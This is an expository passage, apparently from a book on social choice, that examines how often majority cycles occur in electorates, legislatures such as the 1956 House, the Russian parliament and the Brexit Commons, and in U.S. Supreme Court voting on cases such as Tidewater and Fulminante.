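The simplest model, called impartial culture, assumes that every ranking of the options is equally likely and that voters form their rankings independently. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, lists the chance of a Condorcet winner under this model for odd numbers of voters, which rule out ties between any two options. The table converts these figures to the chance that there is no Condorcet winner.

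| Number of options | 3 voters | 15 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 5 | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 24% | 35% | 37% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance is 49 per cent. Extra options clearly matter more than extra voters.

Options can tie when the number of voters is even. If four people rank three options at random, one option beats both the others only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for three people. In the remaining cases with four people, ties prevent this, because a majority cycle is impossible. Each of the three majorities in a cycle would need at least three of the four votes, or nine votes in all. A person with transitive preferences can agree with at most two of the three results, so four people can cast at most eight of those votes. Ties become rarer as groups grow. Two equally popular options tie about 14 per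 cent of the time among 32 voters and 2.5 per cent of the time among 1,000.

Real voters usually agree, at least a little, about which options are better. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model in which rankings are less likely the more they differ from a reference ranking. However weak this tendency is, the option at the top of the reference ranking becomes almost certain to be the Condorcet winner as the electorate grows. A slight shared preference that has little effect in a committee can therefore decide nearly every comparison in a national election. For example, if each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B, A beats B 58 per cent of the time among 101 voters and 98 per cent of the time among 10,001.

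But departures from randomness can also make cycles more common. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), the mathematician Lisa Sauermann disproved the claim by William Gehrlein, author of the standard book on the subject, that impartial culture makes a Condorcet winner least likely. With three options, the worst case is when every voter holds one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, each with equal probability. Three voters then produce a cycle 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent under impartial culture, and a large electorate almost always produces one. So theory alone cannot show that impartial culture overstates how often real majorities cycle.

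### The search for real examples

For a long time there was little evidence on how often majorities cycle. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructed the likely preferences of voters in seven elections and found a consistent majority ranking in six. A 2014 review by Adrian Van Deemen still concluded that the practical importance of cycles was unsettled, which Barbaro and Kurella attributed largely to a lack of reliable data. They found only two national elections in the earlier research that had probably produced a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016.

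Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported both Danish findings. His *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001) describes a cycle in a poll that compared possible prime ministers two at a time, and his later study of elections between 1973 and 2005 is the source for the 1994 case. The poll is good evidence that a large electorate can have circular preferences, but poor evidence of how often this happens, since researchers are more likely to notice a poll with a cycle than one without.

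### Surveys from 253 elections

Barbaro and Kurella used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a collection of national post-election surveys, and kept every election with suitable ratings of at least three parties or candidates. This gave them 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents, or about 1,700 per election. If a respondent gave party A a score of 7 and parties B and C a score of 5, Barbaro and Kurella recorded a preference for A over both B and C, and indifference between B and C. For each pair of parties, they then counted how many respondents preferred each one.

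All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. So did all the presidential elections except Peru's in 2011, where majority preferences formed a cycle. Cycles can also occur among parties that all lose to the Condorcet winner, but only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in the data formed a cycle, compared with about 700 expected under impartial culture.

A survey covers only a sample of voters, so Barbaro and Kurella checked whether a slightly different sample would have changed the result. For each election they drew 10,000 new samples from the original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no sample had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. In Peru's presidential election, about a quarter of the samples had such a cycle. When Barbaro and Kurella gave more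 weight to groups that the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared from every sample, and Alejandro Toledo beat all his rivals in 97 per cent of them.

Cycles were rare even when the contests were close. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368, and D66 also beat GreenLeft. Reversing the first two results would have created a cycle. But only people who rank GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last push both results in that direction. Just 50 of the 938 respondents did so, since few people prefer both a left-wing and a right-wing party to the one in between.

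This pattern is looser than the one Black's theorem requires. Almost every possible ranking turns up in a large survey, and for about half of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties. Preferences still followed ideology closely enough to prevent nearly all cycles.

### How far to trust the surveys

Peru's cycle was fragile, but the conclusion that there was no cycle is also fragile. Weights were available for only some elections, and although they removed the cycle in Peru, they produced cycles in 11 per cent of the new samples from Croatia's 2007 survey.

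When a respondent had not rated a party, Barbaro and Kurella placed it last, though the person may not have heard of it. Giving it the median of other people's ratings instead made no substantial difference to the number of cycles. To allow for careless answers, they added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating and repeated this 10,000 times. Cycles appeared in more than 5 per cent of the trials in only four elections.

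The choice of parties is harder to correct for. The survey teams decided which parties to ask about, and one they left out could have completed a cycle. Most American presidential elections are missing from the data because the surveys asked about only two candidates. The data include neither of the two earlier suspected cases, partly for this reason and partly because the Danish election of 1994 took place before the surveys began. People interviewed after an election may also exaggerate how much they like the winner, which would make a cycle harder to detect.

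### When indifference counts against a party

Another analysis of these surveys seems to contradict Barbaro and Kurella's. Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, tested 1,176 parties in 196 surveys and ruled out a Condorcet winner in 113 of the surveys. The published version (Kalandrakis and Desai, 2025) identifies a Condorcet winner in 13.8 per cent of surveys and gives 42.3 per cent as the maximum share that could have one.

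The difference comes from how they treat people who rate two parties equally. Barbaro and Kurella leave these people out of the comparison. Desai and Kalandrakis require a Condorcet winner to be preferred to each rival by a majority of all respondents, so indifferent people count against it. In the Dutch survey, the 342 people who preferred D66 to the VVD outnumbered those who preferred the VVD, but they were only 36 per cent of respondents, well short of the majority that the stricter definition requires.

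So most of these electorates lacked a strict Condorcet winner, but their preferences were not necessarily circular. In every survey, at least one party may have been undefeated, meaning that no majority of all respondents preferred a rival to it. This is weak evidence against cycles, because a party can easily go undefeated when many people are indifferent. Barbaro and Kurella's method is a stricter test, because a lead of a few people can decide a comparison and so complete a cycle. Their results suggest that electorates rank parties consistently. Desai and Kalandrakis's results indicate that, for many pairs of parties, most people do not prefer the party that the electorate ranks higher.

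### Ranked ballots and internet polls

Ranked ballots record the choices of everyone who voted, so they have no sampling error. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined nearly 2,000 ranked-ballot elections and a much larger set of polls from a free ranked-voting website. Their averages for the website cover only polls that had a Condorcet winner.

| | Elections or polls | Average number of options | Average number of voters | Without a Condorcet winner |
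|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

Both American exceptions were cycles, and both were close. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. If eight people who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed the two, Arab would have beaten everyone. In an Oakland school board election the next year, 24 such reversals would have produced a candidate who beat everyone.

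The internet polls look much less consistent, but Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles among the 5,884 polls without a winner. Cycles therefore left at most 26 per cent of the polls without a winner, and the true figure could be much lower because ties are common in groups of this size. Even 26 per cent is well below the 45 per cent that impartial culture predicts for nine options and very many voters, although this comparison is rough because the polls varied so much in size.

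The number of options probably explains part of the difference between polls and elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters whose preferences fit the spatial model. The share of cases without a Condorcet winner rose from 2 per cent with three options to 41 per cent with 50. All of these cases involved cycles, because an odd number of voters with strict preferences cannot tie.

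### Consistent preferences without consistent action

An agent has to act on its preferences, and electorates often fail to do this. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten either of his main opponents head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first preferences, and Mary Peltola won the seat. According to Barbaro and Kurella's data, Vicente Fox won Mexico's presidential election of 2000 even though he would have lost to each of his rivals in a two-way contest.

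Parliamentary systems partly correct for this after the election. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in 61 per cent of the elections Barbaro and Kurella studied, but it joined the government in 89 per cent. Predicting the government from the electorate's ranking would therefore also require knowing the voting system and how the parties bargain.

### From parties to proposals

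The surveys are most relevant to committees that choose from a short, fixed list. If a board is choosing among four candidates for chief executive, and its members broadly agree about what makes a good one, a cycle would be surprising. But a small group, unlike a large electorate, cannot rely on a slight shared leaning to settle every comparison.

Committees can also write new options, and this matters more. Desai and Kalandrakis point out that a party can beat every existing rival and still lose to a platform that nobody has proposed. For example, suppose the three voters used earlier to illustrate McKelvey's theorem choose among four parties, one at each voter's ideal point and a fourth at the status quo, (2, 1). The fourth party beats each of the others by two votes to one, so a survey would record a Condorcet winner. But in a committee, someone could propose (0.2, 2.2), which beats (2,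 1).

The more proposals members can write, the less likely it is that one proposal beats all the others. Sauermann's formula implies that three members with random preferences over 10,000 options would have a Condorcet winner only about 3 per cent of the time. Members' preferences are not random, but they can conflict in ways that voters' preferences over parties seldom do. If three department heads are dividing a fixed budget and each cares only about his or her own share, every division can be beaten, because two of them can always gain at the third's expense. An equal split loses to one that gives two departments half each, and the excluded head can beat that by offering one of the two a little more than half.

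## Parliamentary and referendum records: disputed cycles and documented deadlocks

Majority cycles ought to be more common in parliaments than in elections, but they are also harder to detect. Scholars still dispute the best-known examples of cycles, and in some of them the body may simply have failed to decide.

### The Powell Amendment

In 1956 the United States House of Representatives considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's decisions against segregation. The House adopted his amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192, as Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records. It then rejected the amended bill.

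William Riker thought the amendment had defeated a bill most members wanted. He explained this by dividing the House into three groups, according to Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013). Republicans disliked federal aid but supported integration. Northern Democrats wanted both, and Southern Democrats wanted the aid but preferred no bill to an integrated one.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
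|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

The three groups had the same rankings as in Condorcet's example, and any two groups could outvote the third. Majorities therefore preferred the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended bill.

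A killer amendment is one whose adoption causes a bill with majority support to fail. Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, point out that if members vote sincerely, a successful killer amendment implies a majority cycle. A majority prefers the original bill to the status quo, since the bill would have passed unamended. A majority also prefers the amended bill to the original, since the amendment was adopted, and a majority prefers the status quo to the amended bill, since that bill failed.

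If Northern Democrats had voted against the desegregation amendment, the original school-aid bill, their second choice, would have become law. Riker argued that their constituents would not let them. A member who voted against desegregation to save school aid would have had to explain the tactic to people who saw only the vote. Before Finocchiaro and Jenkins's study, scholars had identified five likely killer amendments in the history of Congress, and all five concerned race.

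### The comparison that never came to a vote

The House voted first between the amended bill and the original, then between the amended bill and no bill. It never voted between the original bill and no bill, because the amendment had already replaced the original. Most legislatures follow a similar order, so roll calls usually record at most two of the three majorities in a suspected cycle.

Riker's critics, including Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Gerry Mackie in 2003, used different methods, but all doubted that most Southern Democrats had supported the bill before Powell amended it. If most of them opposed federal aid anyway, they and the Republicans formed a majority that preferred no bill to either version. In that case, "no bill" was the Condorcet winner, and the amendment did not change the result.

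Mackie's *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of his book *Democracy Defended* (2003), adds that Riker told the story in two ways. In the first version, either members' real preferences formed a cycle or opponents of school aid had voted strategically for the amendment. In the second, Riker dropped the natural cycle, revised his estimates of what members wanted, and relied on the pressure from constituents. Mackie thinks a 1957 vote on the same issues refutes the second version, because the members who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 now did so. This is a strong objection to the idea that constituents would never tolerate such a vote, but a weaker one to the idea that they would not tolerate it in 1956, since by 1957 members could point to what had happened to the last bill.

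The best evidence on the missing comparison comes from whip counts, the private polls in which party leaders ask their members how they expect to vote. In *Growing the Vote*, Evans (2011) explains that leaders sort the answers into categories such as "yes", "leaning yes" and "undecided". Between 1955 and 1972, more than 70 per cent of the majority party's whip questions were about whole bills or broad policy, so the counts often cover what the roll calls omit. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and several colleagues found a count for the school bill in which enough Southern Democrats answered "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily. Evans and his colleagues concluded that there had been a cycle and that Powell's amendment had killed the bill.

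This is good evidence for the first majority, though a member may say yes to a party leader without meaning it. But it does not establish the whole cycle, because the Democrats' count does not cover the Republicans. Suppose many Republicans preferred the original bill to the amended one and voted for the amendment only to wreck the bill. The original bill would then have beaten both alternatives in sincere votes. The House's majority preferences would have been transitive, even though opponents of school aid had manipulated the House.

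Three options may also be too few. On the same day, the House voted 262 to 158 against a motion to replace the bill with the administration's programme, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*. Some of the 158 members who supported the motion may just have wanted to delay the bill, but others probably wanted a different kind of federal aid, so they do not fit in a group whose first choice was no bill. The amendment probably did defeat a bill that most members would have accepted, but it is much less certain that it did so through a cycle.

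### Riker's other cases

Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for killer amendments in every House roll call from 1953 to 2004. They started with bills that failed after the House had amended them, and used estimates of members' positions to check whether the votes on the amendment and the bill had divided the House along different lines. If both votes follow the same single dimension, Black's result rules out the cycle that a killer amendment requires. Five cases in the 52 years passed their tests, four of them new.

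So cycles rarely decide the fate of a bill, but they may be more common in members' preferences. A majority's leaders can stop an opponent from proposing the amendment, and members who see the danger can vote it down. Passing these tests also doesn't supply the missing comparison. Finocchiaro and Jenkins name an older, better-documented case, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary. It came to a vote in its original form two months after an amendment about race had killed it.

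Mackie judges the historical evidence more harshly. Besides the Powell Amendment, he re-examines Riker's accounts of the Wilmot Proviso, an attempt in the 1840s to keep slavery out of territory taken from Mexico, and of Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) reports critics' complaint that Riker and his followers found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics, and Mackie's argument that each one either did not happen or rests on extremely weak evidence. Mackie thinks professional politicians are too alert for such tricks to work. He also finds a contradiction in Riker, who said that votes cannot reveal what people want but also that agenda setters know it well enough to exploit it.

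Dowding calls the case studies the finest part of Mackie's book but defends much of Riker's theory, arguing that strategic voting may be common even if agenda manipulation is rare. Different voting rules can also pick different winners from the same preferences, with no neutral way to say which winner represents the will of the people. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) writes that pluralists accept that cycles are everywhere and consider them good for democracy, much as Buchanan did.

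A dozen disputed examples are weak evidence that legislatures often have circular preferences. They are not much better as evidence that such preferences are uncommon, because for most other votes nobody recorded the comparisons that would reveal a cycle.

### The Russian parliament, 1990–1993

The case for cycling is stronger in Russia's first competitively elected legislature, because the same question kept returning. Andrews (2002) argues in *When Majorities Fail* that inadequate rules and a chaotic party system made it nearly impossible for this parliament to pass a coherent programme. Her main example is the debate on a new constitution, in which majorities cycled so badly that the deputies could not settle on a draft.

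In *Legislative Instability*, a later chapter of the book, Andrews observes that the cycling occurred just when conditions in the parliament matched those in the theory. Deputies were choosing on several dimensions at once, they belonged to more than two partisan groups, and their committees were weak. Because a single debate could be a fluke, she also analyzes votes statistically to find out whether cycling went beyond the constitution and the session that debated it. Such analyses usually estimate deputies' positions from the votes that took place and then infer how a majority would have voted on comparisons that were never put to a vote, so they are only as reliable as the estimated positions.

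The deadlock increased the power of the parliament's chairman, Ruslan Khasbulatov. By Andrews's account, it allowed him to monopolise the agenda and keep deputies occupied with reducing the powers of the president, Boris Yeltsin. As long as no draft could hold a majority, Khasbulatov could return to the question whenever he liked, without having to lead a majority through the sequence of votes described in McKelvey's theorem.

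This badly hurt the deputies. In *Implications of Disequilibrium in Transitional Legislatures*, Andrews describes a parliament that spent a year trying to weaken the president while the economy shrank, organised crime grew and much of the military went unpaid. It could have passed a constitution that strengthened the legislature and let the deputies keep their seats, but it did not. Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in September 1993, and all the deputies lost their jobs.

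The failure to pass a constitution does not by itself prove that preferences were circular, because a minority could block every draft. Constitutional changes needed two-thirds of the Congress of People's Deputies, the larger body from which the parliament was drawn. Andrews's claim therefore depends on how majorities shifted during the debate. Her explanation also accounts for the chairman's unusual influence, which a blocking minority would not obviously have given him.

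### Eight rejected options for Brexit

By 27 March 2019, the British House of Commons had twice rejected the government's agreement for leaving the European Union. That day, MPs voted on eight alternatives and could support as many as they liked. Offsetting Behaviour's *An odd kind of cycle* (2019) reproduces the BBC's tally.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A referendum to confirm any deal | 268 | 295 |
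| A customs union with the EU | 264 | 272 |
| Labour's plan, which included a customs union | 237 | 307 |
| Common Market 2.0, a closer economic relationship | 188 | 283 |
| Cancelling Brexit if the alternative was no deal | 184 | 293 |
| Leaving without a deal on 12 April | 160 | 400 |
| A managed exit without a full deal | 139 | 422 |
| Membership of the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area | 65 | 377 |

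On 1 April, MPs rejected four more motions, three of which were new versions of the referendum, the customs union and Common Market 2.0.

Commentators said there was no majority for anything, but this does not show that MPs' preferences were circular. Each option was put to a separate yes-or-no vote, and a no could mean a preference for any of the others. Suppose that MP 1 ranks three options A, B, C, that MP 2 ranks them B, A, C, and that MP 3 ranks them C, A, B. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C head-to-head by two votes to one. But in separate yes-or-no votes, each MP may support only their favourite in the hope of getting it, and all three options would then fail by two votes to one.

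In 2003 the Commons had similarly rejected every option for reforming the House of Lords. It also rejected a fully appointed chamber, the option closest to the status quo, by 323 votes to 245.

The vote on leaving without a deal looks even stranger, because that was the legal default on 12 April if nobody did anything else. Offsetting Behaviour pointed out that MPs had rejected every alternative to this default and then rejected the default itself by 240 votes. The blog's explanation is that MPs were keeping other possibilities open, and a reader added that rejecting an option could also have led to an extension or to the government's agreement. Dowding argues more generally that when choices seem inconsistent, an observer should first ask whether the options meant the same thing each time. Here, leaving without a deal while other plans are still available is a different option from leaving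 without one because time has run out.

### Whether the MPs agreed on how the options were related

In a 2019 article for a London School of Economics blog, List and Spiekermann used the votes to try to arrange MPs in a line so that no opponent of an option stood between two of its supporters. Of the 602 MPs who voted on at least one option on 27 March, 511 fitted such a line. It ran roughly from those who favoured no deal to those who wanted to rule it out or hold another referendum. On 1 April, 550 of 604 fitted a similar line. The MPs largely agreed about which plans were alike, even though they disagreed about what to do.

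On the first line, the median group supported Common Market 2.0, the customs union and Labour's plan, yet all three lost. They could lose because each had supporters in the middle and opponents at both ends, so List and Pettit's result about the median member does not apply.

The line makes a majority cycle less likely, but the ballots are not enough to tell whether there would have been one, because they do not show how an MP ranked two acceptable options. If MPs had no preferences beyond acceptable and unacceptable, the option with more supporters would win each head-to-head comparison, so there could be no cycle, and the referendum would have beaten every other option. But an MP who found both a referendum and a customs union acceptable probably preferred one of them, and those preferences could have produced a cycle.

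List and Spiekermann also warn that they had to take the votes at face value, although parties told their members how to vote on some options, the cabinet abstained, and MPs may have voted tactically. The 91 MPs who did not fit the first line matter too, because 56 of them supported the customs union, which lost by only eight votes.

In a 2019 article for VoxEU, Tyson tried to infer the missing rankings from how early and how often MPs had voted for each option. He reduced the choice to remaining in the EU, leaving with the negotiated deal and leaving without one. He concluded that a large majority preferred the deal to no deal. The other comparisons depended on Labour and Conservative loyalists whose votes revealed little about their preferences. The Condorcet winner was the deal under some assumptions and remaining in the EU under others. A third set of assumptions produced a cycle, in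 which majorities preferred remaining to the deal, the deal to no deal, and no deal to remaining.

Tyson uses a parliament of three to show that one member's ranking can determine whether there is a cycle. Bob ranks the Brexit deal first, no deal second and remaining in the EU third. Charlie ranks no deal first, remaining second and the deal third. If Alice ranks remaining first, the deal second and no deal third, the three have a cycle. If she swaps her first two choices, the deal beats both alternatives. The Commons may therefore have had a cycle in 2019, but its votes do not show that it did.

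### A procedure that would have reached a decision

In January 2019, the economists Toke Aidt, Jagjit Chadha and Hamid Sabourian proposed a different voting procedure, called the Weakest Link. Each MP votes for one option per round, and the option with the fewest votes drops out, until two remain for a final vote. Any plan with a minimum level of support could enter, so the government would lose most of its control of the agenda.

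In the example with options A, B and C, sophisticated MPs would choose A. They know that A would beat either rival in the final and that B would beat C. MP 3 sees that C cannot win and votes for A in the first round to stop B. Sincere MPs could eliminate A in that round. If 25 MPs have MP 1's ranking, 35 have MP 2's and 40 have MP 3's, A gets 25 votes and drops out, though it would have beaten B by 65 to 35 and C by 60 to 40. Nick Begich lost in Alaska for the same reason. For a parliament with both kinds of voter, Sabourian suggested a version that compares the options head to head in each round and eliminates the one with the most losses.

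The procedure always produces a decision, even when there is no Condorcet winner. It does not make circular preferences transitive, so a majority could still prefer another option to the one chosen. The Commons kept to yes-or-no votes. The December 2019 general election gave the Conservatives a clear majority, and the new House then approved a revised withdrawal agreement.

### School budgets in Oregon

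Tyson noted that the threat of no deal might help to pass the withdrawal agreement if MPs voted just before the deadline. Whoever controls the proposals benefits when voters would be badly off if every proposal failed. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied this advantage in the 1970s in Oregon, where school boards had to ask local voters to approve their budgets. If voters refused, the district could raise only an amount fixed by law, which in some districts was too little to open the schools.

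Suppose the median voter wants to spend $5 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $4 million, this voter will accept anything up to almost $6 million. If it is $3 million, the board can get almost $7 million. A board that wants the largest possible budget can therefore get one dollar more for each dollar the fallback is lower. If spending matched the median voter's preference, the fallback would not affect it.

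Romer and Rosenthal found that districts with lower fallbacks tended to spend more, as one would expect if boards were using their power to make proposals. The districts differed in other ways too, which may explain part of the gap in spending. Boards also had less power than the example suggests, because voters could reject a first budget and wait for a smaller one.

There is no cycle here because spending is a single issue. The electorate passes the test of coherence even when a board gets far more spending than the median voter wants.

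### Why legislatures are so stable

In 1981 Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures are so stable if majority preferences over several issues are almost never transitive. Party discipline explains this better than his answer, vote trading, which is often a sign of a cycle. When one party has a majority and its members vote together, the legislature follows the party's decision and other majorities cannot form. But the party still has to reach that decision, and in 2019 the Conservatives were as divided over Brexit as the Commons was.

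Kenneth Shepsle, a student of Riker's, attributed the stability to committees and rules. Dowding credits Shepsle's 1979 article with establishing the idea that institutions bring order to what would otherwise be chaos. Shepsle called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, a policy that is stable only because the rules prevent votes on some alternatives that would beat it. In his model, each committee handles one issue, and members may not amend its bill to change anything else.

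The three voters from the earlier illustration of McKelvey's theorem, with ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), show how this works. If they vote on each issue separately, the median position is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. No change to one issue alone can win a majority, so (2, 0) is stable. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer (1, 0.5) to (2, 0), but the rules do not let anyone propose a change to both issues at once.

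Riker replied that this moves the instability from policies to rules. Members who lose under a rule have a reason to change it, and they can predict at least roughly which outcomes each rule will produce, so members who disagree about policies will also disagree about rules. In the example, the stable policy depends on how the legislature divides the work. Suppose one committee handles the total of the two issues and another handles the difference between them. The median total is 4 and the median difference is 0, so the stable policy is (2, 2). Voter 3 gains from the new division and voters 1 and 2 lose, though nobody's preferences have changed.

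Rules usually last longer than policies. Members who expect to vote on many different questions cannot easily tell whom a rule will favour over time, so it is easier for them to agree on a rule than on any one policy. They are more likely to fight over a rule when they can see how it will affect a decision they care about. The Commons fought over such a rule two days before it rejected the eight options on Brexit. The government normally decides what the House debates, and MPs voted to take that power away for a day so that they could vote on the options.

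## Court records: majorities for a result without a majority for any reason

Unlike roll calls, court records include reasons as well as votes, so they can show whether a court's judgments are logically consistent. Real courts have produced the same inconsistency as the three invented judges in the contract example.

### A statute upheld on two rejected grounds

The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949). An insurance company from the District of Columbia had sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland over an insurance contract. The suit raised no question of federal law. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts hear such suits between citizens of different states, but the District is not a state. In 1940 Congress had passed a statute that let District citizens bring these suits in federal court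 anyway, and the lower courts had held it unconstitutional.

The statute was valid if either of two arguments was right. The first was that the word "states" in Article III covers the District, although Chief Justice John Marshall had rejected that reading early in the nineteenth century. The second was that Congress could rely on its separate power under Article I to govern the District.

| Justices | Does the District count as a state? | Is the Article I power enough? | Is the statute valid? |
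|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 7 to 2 | no, 6 to 3 | yes, 5 to 4 |

Each justice's position was consistent, but the Court upheld the statute although a majority rejected each of the two arguments for it. In his dissent, Felix Frankfurter objected that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result" that different majorities could not accept.

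The inconsistency did not stop the Court from acting, since the insurance company could now pursue its claim in Maryland. But anyone who explained the ruling by ascribing a belief to the Court could predict later rulings wrongly. If the Court believed that Article I lets Congress send extra cases to federal courts, it should also uphold a later statute that depended on that argument alone, yet the same nine justices would have struck such a statute down six to three. An observer would predict this result better by counting the individual justices' views, as Moen's criticism of group agency would suggest.

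Wiley Rutledge's opinion also shows how he ranked the positions he rejected, which votes usually don't reveal. He called Robert Jackson's Article I argument "a dangerous doctrine" and wrote that he would oppose it more strongly than a decision reaffirming Marshall's ruling. Six justices (Rutledge, Frank Murphy and the four dissenters) therefore apparently preferred rejecting both arguments to accepting Jackson's. Whether there was also a majority cycle depends on rankings that the others did not publish. If Jackson's group would rather have struck down the statute than called the District a state, rejecting both arguments was the Condorcet winner. If they cared more about saving the statute, and the dissenters thought Jackson's argument less bad than Rutledge's, there was a cycle.

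### Justice Kennedy's vote

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), one justice noticed a similar conflict and changed his vote to resolve it. Oreste Fulminante had confessed in prison to murdering his stepdaughter, speaking to a paid government informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates. An Arizona court convicted him and sentenced him to death, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession.

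The justices had to decide whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether using a coerced confession can ever be a harmless error (one that made no difference to the verdict), and whether it was harmless in this trial. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it was not a harmless error.

| Justices | Coercion? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result implied by their own answers |
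|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Souter | no | yes | no answer | conviction stands |
| Majority | yes, 5 to 4 | yes, 5 to 4 | no, 5 to 3 | conviction stands, 5 to 4 |

If every justice had voted for the result that followed from their own answers, the Court would have let the conviction stand, even though it found that the confession was coerced and that its use was not harmless.

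Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary. But he noted that no single majority agreed on all three questions, and in this case he accepted the other justices' finding that the confession was coerced. He also thought that admitting it was not a harmless error, so he provided the fifth vote for a new trial. He explained that he wanted to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a death penalty case.

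This is issue-by-issue voting in practice. A majority settled each question, and the result followed from the majorities' answers. Kennedy also checked whether the group's judgments fit together, which Pettit thinks a group agent needs a member to do. He kept his view of the confession and changed only his view of what to do, given that most of his colleagues disagreed with him.

No rule required Kennedy to defer to his colleagues. If one justice in the majority had done the same in *Tidewater*, the Court would have struck down the statute. Rutledge, for example, could have accepted that most justices did not regard the District as a state, which would have left him with only the Article I argument, which he rejected. Discretion over when to defer gives a justice considerable power, since Kennedy could have produced either result in *Fulminante* without misreporting his opinion on any question.

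### Voting on the result

The Supreme Court normally follows a conclusion-based procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) explains that the Court rules for whichever outcome at least five of the nine justices support. This practice is longstanding, but neither the Constitution nor any federal statute prescribes it. If the participating justices split equally, the lower court's decision stands but does not become a precedent for other cases.

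The pattern in *Tidewater* recurred in 2010 in *McDonald v. City of Chicago*. Two years earlier, the Court had held that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep and bear arms, and it now had to decide whether this right also limits states and cities. Stearns (2021) sets out the votes in *Modeling Narrowest Grounds*. Four justices relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Clarence Thomas rejected that ground and relied on the same amendment's protection of citizens' "privileges or immunities". The other four rejected both grounds. The Court therefore applied the right to Chicago by five votes to four, although the justices rejected the due process argument by five to four and the privileges or immunities argument by eight to one.

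Several scholars have proposed changing the procedure. David Post and Steven Salop would count the votes on each issue, which would have reversed the result in *McDonald*. Jonathan Nash would do this only for issues of fact and keep voting on the outcome for issues of law. Kornhauser and Sager, who first drew attention to the doctrinal paradox, suggest that judges vote on which method to use. But judges who know what result each method will produce may choose the method that gives the result they want. In *Tidewater*, for example, the five justices who thought the statute valid could have chosen to vote on the outcome.

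The International Court of Justice comes closer to voting issue by issue. Its judges vote separately on each operative clause of a judgment, so one majority may find that the court has jurisdiction and a different majority may find that a state broke a treaty. They do not vote on every step in the reasoning behind a clause, so an inconsistency could still arise there.

Counting the decisions that lack a majority opinion is a poor way to measure how often judgments conflict. The count would include many cases in which justices preferred broader or narrower versions of the same reason, and it would miss *Fulminante*, in which every question had a majority opinion. Stearns regards cases like *McDonald* as a limited category, but he is describing their structure, not estimating how often they occur. The Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases, so even a good count would be weak evidence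 about ordinary courts.

### Finding a reason that lower courts can follow

Lower courts have to apply the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions even when no opinion has a majority. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court said that the holding in such a case is the position of the justices who supported the result on the "narrowest grounds". Stearns explains that the narrowest opinion is the one that would let the most later claims succeed when the Court has rejected a claim, and the fewest when it has accepted one.

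The Marks rule works well when the opinions lie on a single line. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), the Court considered a claim that a political party had drawn electoral districts unfairly in its own favour. Four justices thought courts should never hear such claims, and four would have let this one proceed. Kennedy rejected this claim but left open whether a later one might succeed. He stood between the two groups, so his ground for the result was the narrowest, even though no other justice shared it. Here the rule picks out the median justice, whose judgments are consistent because they belong to one person.

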